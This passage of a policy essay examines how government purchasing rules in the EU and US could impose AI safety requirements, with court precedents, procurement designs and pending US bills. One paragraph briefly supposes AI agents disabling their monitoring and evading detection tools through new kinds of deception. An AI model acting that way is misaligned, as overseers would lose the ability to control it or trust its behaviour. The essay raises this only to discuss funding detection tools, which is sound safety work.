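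For these risks, the realistic alternative to a purchasing requirement is usually a law. One reason to prefer a law is that companies can avoid a purchasing requirement by not bidding. If four developers protect their models against misuse and a fifth sells only to private customers without adding those protections, a criminal can use the fifth developer's model. The part of the economists' objection about differences in developers' costs is not a reason to prefer a law, because a law that demands the same tests from every developer would ignore those differences too.

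Weitzman's reasoning therefore supports fixed requirements for catastrophic AI risks, but only if every developer has to meet them. Being able to influence foreign developers through purchasing is also less of an advantage for AI than for factory pollution, because governments can regulate AI sold in their territory wherever the developer is based, as the EU's AI Act already does.

### How far the law lets a buyer reach

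EU rules require purchasing conditions to concern what is being bought, which makes it hard for governments to demand a general safety policy from a developer. Britain has kept a similar rule since leaving the EU. Its guidance, *Module 7 assessment and award of contracts*, requires award criteria to relate to the subject matter of the contract.

The EU may soon slightly loosen its requirement that social and environmental conditions be linked to the contract. In September 2026 the European Commission proposed a Public Procurement Act to replace the current directives. The Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act* confirms that a link would still be needed. A leaked draft accepted indirect links as well as direct ones, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Proposed EU Public Procurement Regulation*. That could help a buyer set conditions for the companies that supply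 a developer's data or computing, but probably not for models the buyer isn't purchasing.

Excluding a company for its conduct may be easier than requiring it to have a policy. European buyers can already reject bidders for grave professional misconduct, which might include lying about safety tests. The leaked draft would also let them exclude a company they considered too unreliable to handle risks to public safety. That power could become the best legal route to company-wide AI safety in Europe, though officials could abuse such a vague test. In *Commission Proposes EU Public Procurement Act*, Jones Day says it doesn't expect the act to be adopted before late 2027.

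In the United States, presidents usually base conditions for contractors on the Procurement Act of 1949, which is meant to give the government an "economical and efficient system" for buying. In 1979 a federal appeals court let President Carter deny large contracts to companies that ignored his wage and price guidelines. The court asked whether a policy had a "sufficiently close nexus" to economy and efficiency, according to The Government Contractor's *How Presidential Power Over Procurement Can Be a Vehicle for Social Change* (2022). Lower wages and prices could plausibly save the government money.

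Courts were stricter about Covid-19 vaccination. In September 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to add a clause to their contracts that, as the Fifth Circuit described it, required contractors to ensure that their entire workforce was vaccinated, with limited exceptions. The Office of Management and Budget formally found that this would improve economy and efficiency, according to the opinion in Georgia's challenge, published by FindLaw. Three appeals courts nevertheless held that Biden had exceeded his authority, according to *Navigating a New Judicial Landscape*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley.

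The Eleventh Circuit, one of the three, held that the president may direct officials only as they carry out the Act's specific provisions, according to Morrison Foerster's *Eleventh Circuit Narrows Scope of Nationwide Preliminary Injunction of Contractor Vax Mandate*. It found nothing in the Act that let agencies "base every procurement decision on the health of the contracting workforce" (quoted in Keaney's *Eleventh Circuit Concludes Federal Contractor Vaccine Mandate Will Likely Fail*). A fourth appeals court upheld the mandate but withdrew its ruling after Biden ended the policy in 2023. In 2025 the Fifth Circuit accepted a $15 minimum wage that covered contractors' employees only for work connected with federal contracts.

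A requirement to test the model that an agency is buying should easily satisfy any of these courts, because an unsafe product is a bad purchase. A requirement to protect the model against theft is also reasonably related to the contract, since someone who steals the model can study it for ways to attack the agency's system. A president would have a much weaker legal case for demanding a safety policy that covers every model a developer trains.

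Congress could remove that obstacle by passing a law. In 2018 it barred agencies from contracting with companies that use certain Huawei and ZTE equipment, even if they use it only for work unrelated to the government. But if a company-wide AI safety condition needs an act of Congress, purchasing loses much of its speed advantage over regulation.

Federal purchasing conditions can also fail because they restrict competition. In 2025, a construction company argued before the GAO, the congressional watchdog that hears complaints about federal contracts, that a compulsory labour agreement illegally restricted competition. An AI developer could make the same argument about a minimum safety standard, but the purchasing agency could answer that it needs a safe product.

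American states face a different limit. Wisconsin once refused to buy from any company that had broken federal labour law three times in five years. It blacklisted the manufacturer Gould in 1982 over violations at divisions outside Wisconsin, none of which Gould still owned. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously struck down the policy in 1986. Because Wisconsin admitted that it wanted to deter violations, a job Congress had already given to a federal board, the Court said that calling the policy a purchasing decision was "a distinction without a difference".

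States can still act as ordinary buyers. In 1993 the Supreme Court let a Massachusetts agency require a labour agreement for the clean-up of Boston Harbor, because a private owner might have wanted one to keep the project on schedule. California is fairly free to act on AI while it has no comprehensive federal law to conflict with. If Congress passes a law that displaces state regulation, a purchasing condition that covers only the state's own chatbot would be much more likely to survive than one that covers the vendor's whole business.

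The table gives the likely position for four demands. Courts have not ruled on any of them for AI.

| Demand | EU public buyers | US federal agencies | US states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the purchased model for dangerous capabilities | Probably allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Protect the purchased model from theft | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| Maintain a safety policy for every model the company trains | Probably not allowed | Doubtful without a new law | Possible unless Congress displaces state rules |
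| Exclude companies that have broken an AI safety law | Possible for serious misconduct | Possible under existing exclusion rules | Risky if it adds a penalty to a federal law |

### Designs that could strengthen the lever

Vendors are more willing to meet governments' safety requirements when governments buy together. Suppose ten cities would each bring a vendor $2 million in profit before testing, and each wants its own $3 million safety test. The vendor would turn them all down. If the cities agree to accept one test, the vendor earns $17 million. The vendor could still build a separate version just for the group, though.

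EU countries already have joint schemes for buying defence equipment and medical supplies. The new Act would leave these in place, according to a leaked draft of the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*. In the United States, a 2025 executive order set out to consolidate much federal purchasing at the General Services Administration (GSA). It made no exception for the Defense Department or Homeland Security, despite their unusual needs, according to Jenner & Block's *Executive Order Aims to Consolidate GWACs at GSA*. A single large buyer could bargain harder for safety, but it could also remove a requirement from thousands of purchases at once.

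Governments can get some of the benefits of joint purchasing by adopting a shared external standard instead. The US government launched the Energy Star label for efficient computers in 1992, and President Clinton ordered agencies to buy qualifying machines the next year. The EU later used the same specifications in its rules for government purchases of office equipment. Manufacturers could therefore design for one standard on both sides of the Atlantic. Private customers could look for the same label, and had a reason to because efficient computers saved them electricity. An AI label would be harder to create because a model's safety is much harder to measure than a computer's power use.

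Buyers can also make safety a minimum requirement instead of awarding points for it. FedRAMP works roughly this way, since a vendor generally can't make up for missing approval with a lower price. The Commission's proposed Act relies more on points. Quality would normally count for at least 30 percent of the score, but buyers could choose which qualities to reward, so a buyer could give 28 points to design and delivery and 2 to safety. Buyers could depart from the 30 percent rule if they explained how else they would ensure quality, such as through minimum requirements, according to the press release reproduced in Europalov's *Forordning om offentlige anskaffelser (forslag 2026)* (2026).

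The most ambitious option is to promise a purchase before the product exists. In July 2020 the US government agreed to pay Pfizer and BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of a Covid-19 vaccine, with payment due only after regulators had authorized the vaccine and the companies had delivered it. The companies knew they would have a buyer, and the government didn't have to pay for a vaccine that failed. The EU's proposed Act would let a public body buy research and the resulting product through a single procedure.

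A similar promise would have less influence on a frontier developer, since $1.95 billion is only about 2.4 percent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in October 2026. The same amount could transform a small company that builds tools for detecting when an AI agent has disabled its monitoring. But the government would have to define success in advance, which is harder for these tools than for a vaccine, where researchers can count infections in a trial. A tool might pass every agreed test and still miss a new kind of deception.

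### Washington's other options

The US government can already examine some frontier models before anyone buys them. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers give officials access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But the Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on Anthropic's models that month, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare described the result in October as a de facto licensing system.

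The framework covers models whether or not an agency buys them, so it applies more widely than GSA's clause. Its main weakness is secrecy. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. GSA, by contrast, published drafts of its clause and changed them in response to comments.

Purchasing could strengthen the voluntary framework. GSA could refuse to buy a frontier model unless its developer had submitted it for evaluation before release. This would require little extra from developers that already take part and give them an advantage over those that don't. But officials would have to define what counts as passing, or the condition would show only that an evaluation took place.

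Congress is considering stronger measures. By December 4, 2026, members had put forward three major proposals, which the AI policy publication Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The proposals differ in how much they would demand. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people, which is the closest of these ideas to the economists' fee.

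Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but a bill would normally still need President Trump's signature. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so purchasing rules could be useful in the meantime. They could become a burden once a law applied. Brännlund and colleagues warn that extra purchasing conditions do more harm than good when other policies already deal fully with a problem.

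### Does buying lead to law?

Purchasing rules can make it easier to pass a law by showing that a requirement is practical and what it costs. They also give some companies a reason to support the law, since a developer that already pays for longer testing to win public contracts would like its rivals to have the same expense. American car safety standards followed roughly this path, applying first to government fleets and later to all new cars. Minimum wages are another example. In 1936 Congress set minimum pay and maximum hours for companies that supplied the federal government, and two years later it extended similar protections to much of the private economy.

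But politicians can also use a purchasing rule to show that they have acted, which may reduce the pressure for a law. In 2014 President Obama set a higher minimum wage for workers on new federal contracts, and Biden later raised it to $15 an hour. When Trump revoked Biden's order in March 2025, the general federal minimum had been $7.25 since 2009. Obama acted because Congress had refused to raise the general minimum, so his order may not have affected the chances of a general increase. The 1938 law also had other causes, including a Supreme Court that had become more willing to uphold wage laws.

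The content of an AI purchasing rule may matter more than its effect on political pressure. Legislators in a hurry tend to borrow from existing rules, as the first car safety regulators did. A purchasing rule that specifies which dangerous capabilities to test for and what results are acceptable would give them something useful to copy. GSA's current clause would be much less useful because it sets no minimum level of safety.
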